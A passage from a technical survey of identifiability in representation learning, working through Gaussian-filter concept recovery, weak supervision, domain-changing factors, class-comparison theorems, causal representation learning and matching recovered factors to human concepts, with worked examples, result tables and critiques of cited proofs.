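Suppose two models produce the same base dataset and the same filtered datasets. The atoms count as identifiable if, after some renumbering, the two models' values satisfy

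ũ_i(x) = λ_i (u_i(x) + w_i), with λ_i ≠ 0,

for every picture x. Each atom therefore has an arbitrary zero, unit and sign, like a temperature scale that might also run backwards. The atoms do not mix with one another, even if they belong to the same concept. This is a stronger result than recovering a two-dimensional concept only as a plane, and it depends on a condition on the datasets that rules out such mixing.

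The datasets do not determine the latent coordinates outside the chosen atoms. Let u₁ be warmth, u₂ be elongation, and r be a third coordinate that completes the latent space. A second model could use r′ = r + u₁² instead of r, with its mixing function and base density adjusted to match, and it would produce the same datasets. Both models assign the same warmth to every picture, but making a picture warmer while holding the other coordinates fixed has a different effect in each, because raising u₁ with r′ fixed changes r.

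The theorem therefore supports measuring a concept but not editing it in a given picture. Rajendran and colleagues describe the guarantee as sufficient for controllable generation, which is true for generating new pictures. A user can sample pictures from the base distribution and keep those that pass the learned filter, because the filter requires only the concept values.

### Why the log-odds are quadratic

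The proof compares each filtered dataset with the base dataset. Let S_e be the set of atoms on which dataset e filters, and let b_{e,i} be its target for atom i. Dividing the filtered density by the base density cancels p(z), and taking logarithms gives

log p_e(z) − log p(z) = −Σ_{i∈S_e} (u_i − b_{e,i})² / (2σ²) + constant.

Expanding the square separates a quadratic and a linear term for each atom:

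Σ_{i∈S_e} [ −u_i² / (2σ²) + b_{e,i} u_i / σ² ] + constant.

This difference is the log-odds that a picture x = f(z) came from the filtered dataset rather than the base dataset, if both are equally likely beforehand. The term from the unknown f cancels, as in the argument about time segments. Anyone with enough pictures from both datasets can therefore estimate these log-odds without knowing f or Z.

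Because p(z) cancels, the log-odds depend only on the atoms in the filter, not on the latent dimension. This holds even if the base density involves a thousand factors with complicated dependencies.

### A case with two atoms

Take warmth u₁ and elongation u₂, with σ = 1 and these filtered datasets:

- Dataset 1 filters on warmth, with target 2.
- Dataset 2 filters on elongation, with target 1.
- Dataset 3 filters on both, with target 0 for each.

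Leaving out constants that do not depend on the picture, the log-odds are

L₁ = −½(u₁ − 2)²
L₂ = −½(u₂ − 1)²
L₃ = −½u₁² − ½u₂².

Adding the first two and subtracting the third cancels the squares:

L₁ + L₂ − L₃ = 2u₁ + u₂ − 2.5.

If the single filters have targets b₁ and b₂ and the joint filter has targets b₁′ and b₂′, the result is (b₁ − b₁′)u₁ + (b₂ − b₂′)u₂ plus a constant. The table shows what this adds for four pictures. Its last column uses a different joint filter, which repeats the targets 2 and 1.

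| Warmth, elongation | L₁ | L₂ | L₃ | L₁ + L₂ − L₃ | L₁ + L₂ − L₃ if the targets coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3, 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −6.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

All four pictures here lie one unit from both single-filter targets, so L₁ and L₂ each have the same value for all four. The linear expression has a different value for each picture.

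The linear expression is still only one number, while the user wants warmth and elongation separately. To separate them, the proof looks at how the log-odds change from one picture to a slightly different one. Differentiating gives

dL₃ = α₁ dL₁ + α₂ dL₂, where α₁ = u₁/(u₁ − 2) and α₂ = u₂/(u₂ − 1).

We can measure the ratios α₁ and α₂ from the pictures in any coordinate system, because they only compare changes in observable quantities. Each value of α₁ corresponds to exactly one warmth, u₁ = 2α₁/(α₁ − 1). The first picture in the table has α₁ = −1 and the second has α₁ = 3, so their warmths are 1 and 3. Elongation follows from α₂ in the same way.

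If the joint filter repeats both targets, then L₃ = L₁ + L₂ and both ratios equal 1 for every picture, so the third dataset adds no information. If only the warmth targets coincide, α₁ is always 1, but α₂ still reveals elongation.

Rajendran and colleagues remark that equal targets in all the datasets would prevent identifiability, but under their other assumptions some identifiability remains. L₁ alone determines the distance |u₁ − 2|. An encoder that outputs 2 + |u₁ − 2| would preserve this distance but give warmths 1 and 3 the same value. The proof assumes a differentiable map between the two models' latent spaces, which extend without limit in every direction. This rules out the encoder, because its function has a corner at 2 and never goes below 2. The only remaining ambiguity is a reversal of the whole scale, which the definition permits. This result fits their other remark that one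 fewer dataset might be enough under suitable assumptions.

Relying on smoothness is risky with real data. If the collection contains only cold and very warm pictures, with none near the target, an encoder can reverse the scale on one side of the gap and bend inside the gap, where there is no data to show it. Networks with piecewise-linear units can also represent the corner itself. Using different targets removes the need to rely on smoothness.

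### How many datasets n atoms need

The calculation above treated the targets as known, but the theorem does not assume they are. The user does not even need to specify which atoms each dataset filters on. The proof first recovers this information from the pictures with the highest log-odds.

When a dataset is filtered on one atom, the log-odds are highest for the pictures that match the target, which form a surface of dimension d − 1, or d − 2 if the filter uses two atoms. We can add the log-odds of several datasets and find the dimension of the surface where the sum is highest. This dimension tells us how many different atoms those datasets filter on in total. Repeating this count for every group of datasets determines which datasets share atoms, up to the atoms' names.

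The next step is to recover the targets. In the example, the pictures that maximise L₂ all have elongation 1. Among those pictures, L₁ peaks at warmth 2 and L₃ peaks at warmth 0. Where L₁ peaks, L₃ is 2 below its own peak. This drop must equal half the squared distance between the two targets, so the targets are 2 units apart. Similar comparisons determine all the targets for an atom up to a common shift and a reversal of sign.

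Two diversity conditions make these steps work in general. One is that every atom can be isolated, meaning that for any two atoms i and j, some dataset filters on i but not j, and another filters on j but not i. The calculation of the warmth targets relied on this condition when it used dataset 2 to hold elongation fixed. If every dataset filtered on both warmth and elongation, we could rotate their directions within the plane they span, rotate the targets to match, and leave every sum of squares unchanged.

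The other condition generalises the cancellation. It uses a matrix M with one row per filtered dataset and one column per atom. An entry is 1/σ² if the dataset filters on the atom and 0 otherwise. M must have rank n, and there must be a set of weights, one per dataset, that cancels every atom's quadratic terms but leaves every atom's linear term nonzero. In the example, the weights are 1, 1 and −1.

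If there were only n filtered datasets, M would be a square matrix of full rank, so a weighted sum of its columns could be zero only if every weight were zero. The condition therefore requires at least n + 1 filtered datasets, or n + 2 datasets counting the base dataset. This number is usually enough, because the condition holds with probability one if every n rows of M are linearly independent and the targets come from a continuous distribution.

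For n atoms, a simple design uses one dataset for each atom and one that filters on all of them, but the joint filter may discard too many pictures. If each filter keeps a tenth of the pictures and the atoms are independent, a filter on five atoms keeps one picture in 100,000. A chain of filters on at most two atoms each also satisfies both conditions. For four atoms, the datasets would filter on {1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4}, with two different targets for each atom, and alternating plus and minus signs would cancel the squares.

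An older argument, which Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) developed for the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE), requires more datasets. The iVAE uses an auxiliary variable to recover latent factors. Applied to concepts, the argument treats u_i and u_i² as separate unknowns, 2n in total. Each filtered dataset gives one linear equation, so recovery takes 2n + 1 datasets including the base. Solving the equations shows that each new value ũ_i and its square are polynomials of degree at most 2 in the old values. If ũ_i contained a quadratic term, ũ_i² would have degree 4, so ũ_i must be linear in the old values plus a constant.

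The newer proof needs fewer equations because it uses the fact that u_i² is the square of u_i. For one atom both proofs need 3, but for fifty atoms the newer proof needs 52 and the older one 101. The saving depends on filters that involve several atoms at once. If every dataset filters on a single atom, the squares can cancel only if each atom has two datasets with different targets, which brings the total back to 2n + 1 for n atoms. The newer proof lets the noise variance differ between atoms but, unlike the older one, requires each atom's variance to be the same in every dataset.

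Rajendran and colleagues contrast their count with the number of interventions needed to recover every factor. But interventions can also reveal how the factors influence one another, whereas the filtered datasets for five atoms yield five numbers per picture and no causal graph.

### Learning the atoms with classifiers

The log-odds also suggest a training method. For each filtered dataset, a classifier learns to distinguish its pictures from base pictures. With balanced classes and unlimited data, the best classifier outputs exactly the log-odds. All the classifiers share one encoder, which turns a picture into n numbers h₁, …, h_n, and the final layer for dataset e must have the form

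α_e − Σ_k β_{e,k} h_k² + Σ_k γ_{e,k} h_k.

This layer can reproduce the log-odds if each h_k is one of the atoms, up to scale and shift. A small penalty on the coefficients β encourages each classifier to use few atoms.

In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with n + 1 filtered datasets of 5,000 samples each. They drew the latent factors from a mixture of three Gaussians. The nonlinear mixing function was a network with one hidden layer of 16 units, and the encoder had two hidden layers of 32 units. The table gives averages over five random seeds, with the reported spread.

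| Atoms, latent factors, observed variables | Mixing | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | Linear | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.03 |
| 2, 3, 4 | Nonlinear | 0.94 ± 0.06 | 0.96 ± 0.04 |
| 3, 4, 6 | Linear | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.86 ± 0.08 |
| 3, 4, 6 | Nonlinear | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.07 |
| 4, 8, 10 | Linear | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| 4, 8, 10 | Nonlinear | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |

The high R² scores show that the encoder's outputs contain nearly all the information about the atoms. The MCC scores are weaker than they look, because this theorem guarantees recovery of each atom up to scale and shift, which would give an MCC of exactly 1. A high R² with an MCC of 0.87 suggests that the learned values still mix the atoms to some extent. Nonlinearity does not obviously explain this, because the scores for three and four atoms are no better with linear mixing.

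The design of the datasets may be part of the reason. The set-up describes the concepts as atomic. If this means that each dataset was filtered on one atom, then n + 1 datasets would give only one atom a second target, and the cancellation condition would fail for the others. The good scores would then be due more to the smoothness of the networks than to the theorem.

These tests are also very small. The largest case in the table has ten observed variables and eight factors, while a picture has thousands of pixels and perhaps hundreds of factors. The simulation used the Gaussian filter that the theorem assumes and included no competing method. Further experiments on the image–caption model CLIP and the language model LLaMA start from networks already trained for other purposes, so they do not test recovery from filtered datasets.

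Classifiers can estimate log-odds well only where both datasets have pictures, a practical difficulty that would probably grow with scale. Five standard deviations from the target, the ratio of filtered to base density is e^(−12.5) times its peak, or about four millionths. A dataset of 5,000 pictures provides almost no information about log-odds in that region, so the encoder has to extrapolate.

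### Whether linearity does any work

Rajendran and colleagues justify linear concepts with evidence that trained networks often represent properties such as colour and sentiment as linear directions. Their theorem, however, lets f be almost any function instead of starting from a particular network, so linearity is a very weak assumption.

Suppose warmth is hue plus the square of lighting, which is not linear in the latent coordinates (elongation, hue, lighting). We can replace these coordinates with (elongation, hue + lighting², lighting). This change is smooth and invertible, so a new mixing function can undo it and produce the same pictures. Warmth is now the second coordinate and therefore a linear concept. The same approach works for any smooth quantities that can form part of a coordinate system for the latent space.

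Linearity and an unlimited latent space exclude some concepts. Hue on a colour wheel returns to its starting point, so no single coordinate can represent it continuously. The value of one atom also cannot restrict the possible values of another, which may rule out pairs such as an object's width and its shadow's width. But linearity does not limit how complicated a concept can be in terms of the original factors.

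The Gaussian filter fixes the scale of the recovered value, because the theorem returns the scale on which the filter's errors are Gaussian with the same width at every target. If a model measured warmth on a stretched scale, such as u + u³, the log-odds would no longer be quadratic in the new value, and the width of the noise would vary. If the person sorting the pictures judges brightness to within a certain percentage, so that errors are Gaussian on a logarithmic scale, the method would recover the logarithm of brightness, up to scale and shift. That scale may be sensible, but it comes from the person's errors and not from any linear structure in how the pictures arose.

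The result therefore depends heavily on an assumption that is hard to check. Suppose the variance in dataset 3 of the example is 2 instead of 1. Then

L₁ + L₂ − L₃ = −¼u₁² − ¼u₂² + 2u₁ + u₂ + constant,

and the squares remain. The older argument with 2n + 1 datasets could handle this, but the newer one could not. If the shape of the noise is unknown, and it is only clear that pictures further from the target are less likely to stay, a single filter shows which of two pictures is closer to the target but not by how much. Rajendran and colleagues expect similar theorems to hold for other families of noise, but they prove only the Gaussian case.

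How the dataset was produced matters as much as the shape of the noise. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* describes two alternatives to filtering and leaves them for future work. In the table, u is the concept value, r is the vector of other latent coordinates, and q(u) describes the preference for values near the target.

| How the conditional dataset arises | Log-odds against the base data, up to a constant |
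|---|---|
| Keep pictures with a probability that depends on u | log q(u) |
| Give u the distribution q, and leave r as it usually is at each value of u | log q(u) − log p(u) |
| Draw u from q without regard to r, as in an intervention | log q(u) − log p(u given r) |

A curator who balances a collection so that every level of warmth is equally common creates the second kind of dataset. Its log-odds still depend only on warmth, but they include the unknown base distribution of warmth and are generally not quadratic. In the intervention case, the log-odds also depend on the other factors, unless these are independent of warmth. Ordinary filtering can have a similar problem. If people who look for warm pictures also prefer sharp ones, the log-odds will also depend on sharpness, and the method cannot detect that the user did not intend this.

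### Attempts to relax the filter

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general theory that replaces the Gaussian filter with other ways of changing the latent distribution. It covers any family of datasets that share a mixing function and differ in the distribution of their latent factors. The paper proves that if two models agree on the observed datasets, an invertible map τ connects their latent spaces and preserves the log-density ratio between every pair of datasets. What is identifiable then depends on which maps preserve all the ratios. The argument about two atoms is a special case.

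Their main example uses an exponential tilt:

p_e(z) ∝ p(z) exp(⟨λ_e, z⟩).

A website that promotes warm pictures would create a tilted dataset if each extra unit of warmth multiplied a picture's chance of appearing by the same factor. The log-odds are linear in the latent factors, so there are no squared terms to cancel. If the differences between the tilts span an n-dimensional subspace, the data determine the latent factors' projection onto that subspace up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). Outside the subspace, τ can be arbitrary. This requires only n + 1 datasets, including the reference, which is one fewer than the Gaussian filter requires.

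The less demanding result is also weaker, because the affine map can mix the atoms. Tilts towards different blends of warmth and elongation would recover the plane spanned by these two concepts, but not the axis for each concept. The squared terms in the Gaussian log-odds complicate the equation count, but they also make it possible to separate the atoms. If a user knows that a dataset favours only warmth, mixing is not a problem, because the dataset's log-odds equal warmth up to scale and shift.

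Yi and colleagues use the same ratios to work out when observed datasets determine the distribution of an unseen one. For Gaussian filters with one fixed target per atom, the log-odds of a joint filter are the sum of the log-odds of the single filters. A base dataset and five single-atom datasets therefore determine the distributions for all 32 combinations of the five filters, including the case with no filter. This explains the failure with coinciding targets, where the joint dataset adds no information about the atoms because the other datasets already predict it exactly.

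Their theory still requires all the datasets to cover the same region of the latent space, so it excludes hard cutoffs. If someone keeps every picture with warmth above 2 and discards the rest, the log-odds are constant above the cutoff and minus infinity below it. We can use them to locate the boundary, but not to rank two pictures on the same side of it. Many labelled datasets are closer to this case than to a Gaussian filter.

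None of this extends the n + 2 theorem to filters of unknown shape. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) mentions concept-based learning only as future work. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) needs no formula for the filter because it compares classes of observations, provided that different classes involve sufficiently different sets of concepts. When the assumptions needed to recover individual concepts fail, pairwise comparisons can still recover the class-dependent concepts as a group, though the concepts within the group may remain mixed.

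## Recovering some factors from class labels and other weak labels

The filters in the previous section require someone to judge the warmth of every picture with an error of known shape. Most collections come with cruder information, such as a label for one property, a note that one object is redder than another, a category like "turtle", or the name of the studio that took the picture. This information can still determine some latent factors, although a label for hue guarantees less about recovering hue than many users assume.

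### What a label for one factor guarantees

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) divides disentanglement into two properties. Suppose a generator turns learned coordinates into pictures, and Z₁ is the coordinate meant for hue.

- Z₁ is consistent with hue if the hue never changes while Z₁ stays fixed, whatever the other coordinates do.
- Z₁ is restricted to hue if changing Z₁ alone changes nothing except the hue.

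Z₁ disentangles hue if it has both properties. Neither implies the other, as three models with only hue and lighting show:

| Hue in the picture | Lighting in the picture | Consistent with hue | Restricted to hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | Z₂ | Yes | Yes |
| Z₁ | Z₁ + Z₂ | Yes | No |
| Z₁ + Z₂ | Z₂ | No | Yes |

In the middle model, Z₁ measures hue correctly in every picture, but raising Z₁ to make an object redder also brightens the lamp. In the last model, raising Z₁ changes only the hue, but two pictures with the same Z₁ can have different hues. A user therefore needs consistency to measure a factor and restrictiveness to edit it without changing others.

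Shu and colleagues prove what several kinds of weak supervision guarantee:

| Information about hue | Guarantee for hue |
|---|---|
| The hue of every picture | Consistency |
| Pairs that share a hue, with all other factors drawn again | Consistency |
| Pairs with a note of which object is redder | Consistency |
| Pairs that differ only in hue | Restrictiveness |

The theorem assumes that a picture determines all its factors and that the learned model exactly matches the joint distribution of pictures and their labels or pairings. Rankings work only for a single ordered factor, while labels and shared values can also be used for a group of factors.

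The middle model shows why hue labels do not guarantee restrictiveness. It sets Z₁ to the hue and Z₂ to lighting minus hue. If its coordinates may be correlated, it reproduces every labelled picture with the right frequency. Pairs that differ only in hue rule this model out, because changing Z₁ alone would also change the lighting within a pair. But they allow the last model. A user who wants both properties for hue can combine hue labels with these pairs, without labelling the other factors.

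Labelling every factor also guarantees restrictiveness. If hue depends only on Z₁, elongation only on Z₂ and lighting only on Z₃, then changing Z₁ can't affect elongation or lighting. Two datasets of pairs also guarantee restrictiveness for hue if only elongation and hue change in one and only hue and lighting change in the other.

Shu and colleagues tested these claims with generative adversarial networks on five image datasets. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered objects, they trained 864 models that each targeted one property of one factor. The targeted factors generally scored highest, as the theory predicts. But consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across the models, which the theory does not predict. Shu and colleagues attribute the correlation to the models' inductive biases, and suggest that it led many researchers to believe that labels alone disentangle a factor.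 They also found models in an existing library that had one property without the other. So even if one network trained only on labels produces clean edits, another may not.

### Factors that change between environments

If we know only which studio took each picture, the studio serves as an environment label. Suppose that elongation and hue have the same distribution in every studio, while the distributions of lighting and background colour differ between studios. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) studies this case to train a classifier on labelled environments, or "domains", and use it in an unlabelled one. In its model, all factors are independent within each environment, and moving to another environment applies an increasing or decreasing function to each changing factor.

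They prove that 2s + 1 sufficiently different environments are enough to identify s changing factors individually, up to order and an invertible function of each. Invariant factors do not increase this number. With four changing factors out of 64, the theorem requires 9 environments, while older theorems that treat every factor as changing would require 129.

The count comes from a derivative argument. Let q_i be the log-density of changing factor i, and let Δ be the difference between an environment and a reference environment. Taking differences cancels the term from the unknown f and also the invariant factors. The learned factors ẑ are independent within each environment, so the mixed derivative of their log-density with respect to any two of them, ẑ_k and ẑ_l, is zero. In terms of the true factors, this means

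Σ_i [ Δq_i″ · (∂z_i/∂ẑ_k)(∂z_i/∂ẑ_l) + Δq_i′ · ∂²z_i/∂ẑ_k∂ẑ_l ] = 0.

The sum has two unknowns for each of the s changing factors, and each environment after the reference gives one equation. If 2s of these equations are linearly independent, every unknown is zero, including the product (∂z_i/∂ẑ_k)(∂z_i/∂ẑ_l), so no changing factor can depend on two learned coordinates at once.

If lighting is the only changing factor, three studios can be enough. But if lighting is Gaussian, both its mean and its variance must differ across studios. If only the mean differs, Δq″ = 0, and if only the variance differs, the equations are multiples of one another.

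Kong and colleagues make a weaker claim about the invariant factors, that the data identify them as a block. This claim has a gap, because its main condition can't hold in their model. The condition requires every set of latent values whose definition involves the changing factors to have different probabilities in at least two environments. But for each level of lighting, we can choose a range of hues with probability ½, and let this range move as lighting changes. The definition of the resulting set involves lighting, yet the set has probability ½ in every studio, because hue is independent of lighting and has the same distribution everywhere.

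The gap matters when there are two or more invariant factors. If elongation and hue are independent standard Gaussians, a model can rotate them by an angle that depends on lighting and still fit all the data, as with the complement rule for views. Its "invariant" block then depends on lighting. Unpaired pictures can't reveal this rotation, though pictures of the same object under two lamps would. The problem doesn't arise with a single invariant factor, because there is no second one to rotate it with.

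Kong and colleagues simulated two changing and two invariant Gaussian factors:

| Environments | MCC, changing factors | R², invariant block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The theorem requires five environments here, and the scores are clearly better at five than at three. They keep improving up to seven, probably because a small set of randomly drawn environments may satisfy the condition only narrowly. The invariant factors are standard Gaussians, the case in which the rotation is possible, so the theorem does not explain the good scores for the invariant block.

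They also tested their classifier on images. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 93.5% accuracy, against 91.3% for the best earlier method. The model had four changing factors, but PACS has only four environments, far fewer than the nine required. Training with only the classification loss gave 82.1% accuracy. Adding a term that favours confident predictions in the unlabelled environment raised this to 92.0%, so the latent-variable part contributed only the last 1.5 points. The method classifies well, but these results are weak evidence that it recovers the factors.

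### Comparing classes of pictures

Class labels can also separate concepts. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang model each class as affecting the distribution of some concepts and not others. For example, the shark and turtle classes both involve the ocean, but only the turtle class involves a shell. Their main theorem is that, given two classes, the learned versions of the concepts unique to one class do not depend on any concept of the other.

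Their example has three concepts and four classes, with a 1 where a class affects a concept:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Concept 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Concept 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The proof shows that a learned concept can absorb another only if the learned concept belongs to every class that the other belongs to, which gives a rule for reading this table.

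Suppose we have only classes 1 and 3. Concept 1 belongs to class 1, concept 2 belongs to class 3, and concept 3 belongs to both. The learned concept 1 can't absorb concepts 2 or 3, because both belong to class 3 and concept 1 does not. Likewise, the learned concept 2 can't absorb concepts 1 or 3, because both belong to class 1 and concept 2 does not. The theorem therefore isolates concepts 1 and 2, but not concept 3, which could absorb either of the others because it belongs to both classes.

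Class 4 contains concepts 1 and 2 but not concept 3. Once we add class 4, the learned concept 3 can't absorb concept 1 or 2, so all three concepts are isolated, even without class 2.

The rule depends on a penalty on the number of links between classes and concepts. Mixing concept 3 into the learned concept 1 would add a link between the learned concept 1 and class 3. With only classes 1 and 3, mixing concept 1 into the learned concept 3 adds no link, so the penalty can't prevent it.

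Isolating every class-dependent concept requires, for each concept, a set of classes that all lack it but together contain all the others. Zheng and colleagues call this structural diversity. In the example, three classes satisfy it for three concepts, while the argument behind the 2s + 1 count would require seven. Dog breeds that all bark and all have fur would not satisfy it. Even without structural diversity, the theory recovers the table of which classes have which concepts, up to the order of the concepts. Zheng and colleagues also claim that the factors no class affects can be recovered as a block, but this claim relies on the same condition as the invariant block above and has the same gap.

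### Class labels that jump from 0 to 1

The proof differentiates each concept with respect to the class variables, which treats them as continuous, but real class labels are 0 or 1. A small example shows that this difference can matter.

In this example, one class contains long objects and the other contains red objects. The classes differ only in the means of elongation and hue, which are independent Gaussians with variance 1 within each class. The last two columns give the means after a 45° rotation.

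| Pictures | Elongation | Hue | (Elongation + hue)/√2 | (Elongation − hue)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long objects | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Red objects | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Neither class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the data contain only the first two rows. The true model has two links, one from each class to its own concept. In the rotated model, the sum of the two concepts has the same distribution in both classes, so it needs no link. Their difference needs only one link, because whether a picture belongs to the first class determines whether it belongs to the second. The rotated model fits the data equally well with fewer links, so the penalty selects it over the true model, even though each concept is unique to one class.

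The theorem avoids this failure by requiring the derivatives of the two models to match, which the two classes alone do not ensure. Adding pictures from neither class solves the problem, because the rotated model then needs four links while the true model still needs two. Class comparisons are therefore safer when a picture can belong to several classes or to none. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a picture can have several class labels.

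### Independence within a class

The model also assumes that concepts are independent once the class is known. Zheng and colleagues give the example of wings and feathers, which are related but become independent given that the animal is a bird. This may hold for whether an animal has wings and feathers, but not for their lengths, because larger birds have both longer wings and longer feathers. If two concepts are correlated within a class, a model that requires independent coordinates can't fit the data with the true concepts, so it has to use mixtures of them.

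When the assumption holds, it can do more than the comparison theorem suggests. In the example with classes 1 and 3, if the three concepts are the only factors, the learned concept 3 must be a function of concept 3 alone. The learned concept must be independent of concepts 1 and 2 within each class, and concept 3 is the only one left over, so the argument that isolates a single leftover factor in paired views applies. With two or more shared concepts, rotations are possible again and more classes are needed.

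In simulations with 10,000 samples and ten random runs, Zheng and colleagues obtained higher and less variable MCC scores when the data satisfied structural diversity than when they did not. These results support the theory, but the researchers chose the penalty strength by comparing MCC scores. Computing those scores requires the true concepts, so a user with real pictures could not choose the penalty strength this way.

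On images of clothing, varying one learned coordinate changed the sleeve length of a pullover, and varying others changed its torso length and shoulder width. On handwritten digits, the coordinates changed angle, height and thickness. The researchers inferred these meanings by looking at the pictures, and they showed the coordinates with the largest spread. These datasets have no true concept values to check the meanings against, although the pictures look convincing.

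Faces were harder. On FFHQ, a dataset of 70,000 portraits, several concepts stayed entangled:

| Class variable | Concepts that changed together |
|---|---|
| Age | Skin, eyes and face shape |
| Makeup | Lipstick, eye shadow and powder |
| Gender | Hairstyle, head shape and eyes |

Zheng and colleagues interpret these as groups of concepts that the theory can recover only as a whole. That is plausible, since ageing affects skin and face shape together. But imperfect training could also leave concepts entangled, and the pictures do not show that each group is free of concepts from outside it, since eyes, for example, appear under both age and gender.

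### Factors that influence one another

If factors influence one another within an environment, they are usually not independent there. Suppose photographers choose the lamp after looking at the object, so that elongation and hue both influence lighting, and each studio has its own rule r_u:

lighting = r_u(elongation, hue) + noise.

If we replace lighting with lighting + ½ hue, the result is r_u(elongation, hue) + ½ hue + noise, which has the same form as lighting but a different rule. If the rules can be arbitrary, we cannot distinguish the new factor from the old one, however many studios we observe.

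Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) prove a general limit on such mixing in *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*. They count two factors as connected if they remain dependent once all the others are known. A learned factor may then contain only the true factor and some of its "intimate neighbours", which are neighbours connected to all its other neighbours. In the studio example, elongation and hue become dependent once lighting is known, so all three are connected to each other and each may mix with both of the others.

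*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) narrows this down by assuming Gaussian noise. In the basic version, each factor is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, as in the equation for lighting. The functions and noise levels may change between environments, several may change at once, and nobody needs to know which ones. The theorem recovers the whole causal graph, and each recovered factor may mix only with its "surrounding parents", the direct causes of the factor that also directly cause everything the factor causes.

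In the studio example, elongation and hue have no causes, so the theorem isolates both. Lighting causes nothing, so both its causes count as surrounding parents, and it may mix with either of them. Suppose instead that lighting affects how dark the shadow is, while elongation and hue don't affect it directly. Replacing lighting with lighting + ½ hue would then require an extra arrow from hue to the shadow. The method looks for a sparse graph, so it can exclude this mixture and isolate lighting too.

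To find the direction of the arrows, Ng and colleagues look for factors that cause none of the others. Lighting is such a factor. It enters the log-density only through −(lighting − r_u)²/(2σ²), so the second derivative with respect to lighting is the same at every point. Hue also appears inside r_u, so if r_u is nonlinear, the second derivative with respect to hue generally varies. The method finds a factor with no effects, sets it aside, and repeats the search among those that remain.

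These results require many environments. For a chain in which factor 1 causes factor 2 and factor 2 causes factor 3:

| Assumption or result | Environments | Possible mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 | Factors 1 and 3 may each contain factor 2 |
| Ng and colleagues | 14 | Factor 3 may contain factor 2 |

If the three factors were independent, the 2s + 1 rule would require seven environments and leave no mixing. Ng and colleagues ran a very small test of their method, using simulated data with three factors and two different graphs. The method found the correct graph in both cases, and their plots show a clear match for two factors and a looser one for the third, as the theorem predicts. In a 2026 revision, they withdrew a claim that their result was stronger than one by Jin and Syrgkanis (2023). The two results leave the same mixing, but the earlier one requires changes to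 single factors and information about which environments change the same factor.

### Matching recovered factors to human concepts

If a theorem guarantees recovery of factors only up to their order, someone still has to work out which coordinate represents which factor, for example that coordinate 7 is hue. Hue labels avoid this problem because they assign hue to a coordinate from the start, but environments and class comparisons do not.

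A class label can sometimes single out one latent variable. *Latent Covariate Shift* (2022) considers a model in which one latent variable, called content, is the only cause of the class label. Nonlinear ICA must first recover the noise terms behind all the latent variables, up to order and scale. The noise term that depends on the label must then belong to content.

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, use a small set of pictures with known concept values. They assume that each human concept is a function of one recovered coordinate or one group of them. For each concept, they fit a regression on all the coordinates with a Group Lasso penalty, which sets most coordinates' coefficients to zero. They then pair concepts with coordinates to maximize the total size of the matched coefficients. The method requires no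 interventions.

Their theorem gives a number of labelled pictures that is enough for a correct match. Suppose each concept equals one coordinate plus Gaussian noise, the coordinate has standard deviation 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. The formula then gives these numbers for a 95% chance of matching every concept correctly:

| Coordinates | Largest correlation between coordinates | Labelled pictures that suffice |
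|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | About 130 |
| 10 | 0.036 | About 2,500 |
| 100 | 0.036 | About 3,500 |

The number of labels required grows logarithmically with the number of coordinates, so ten times as many coordinates require only 40% more labels. Correlation is a much bigger problem, because the theorem allows none above about 0.07. That is a severe limit for a method meant to handle causally related factors.

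The numbers are also very conservative. With this little noise, the correct coordinate has a correlation of about 0.995 with its concept. Ten labelled pictures would usually be enough to find it among ten uncorrelated coordinates, because an unrelated coordinate would hardly ever come close to that correlation by chance. Fokkema and colleagues report good results with few labels on synthetic data and images, even when the recovered factors were not fully disentangled. Their more flexible version can match concepts through nonlinear functions, but its guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows without limit.

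A correct match does not remove mixing left by the earlier recovery. If the studio data yield the coordinate lighting + ½ hue, it may still best match human judgements of lighting, and the user will call it "lighting". Its value then rises when an object is redder, even if the lamp has not changed. Fokkema and colleagues call unrelated information inside a learned concept "concept leakage". To detect it here, the user needs labelled pictures in which hue varies while lighting stays the same.

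## What sparse connections reveal without recovering every factor

The methods so far have all relied on something beyond the observations, such as pairs, filters or labels. The pattern of which factors affect which measurements can also separate factors, even if nobody knows the pattern in advance. This is because a model that mixes two factors usually needs more connections than the true model. The comparison of classes used a version of this idea when it penalised links between classes and concepts.

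### Why mixing adds connections

Suppose three instruments, A, B, and C, measure each object. A responds only to elongation, B only to hue, and C to both. In the table, a 1 marks a connection. The last two columns describe a second model, whose first factor is still elongation but whose second is hue plus elongation.

| Instrument | Elongation | Hue | Ẑ₁ = elongation | Ẑ₂ = hue + elongation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
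| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

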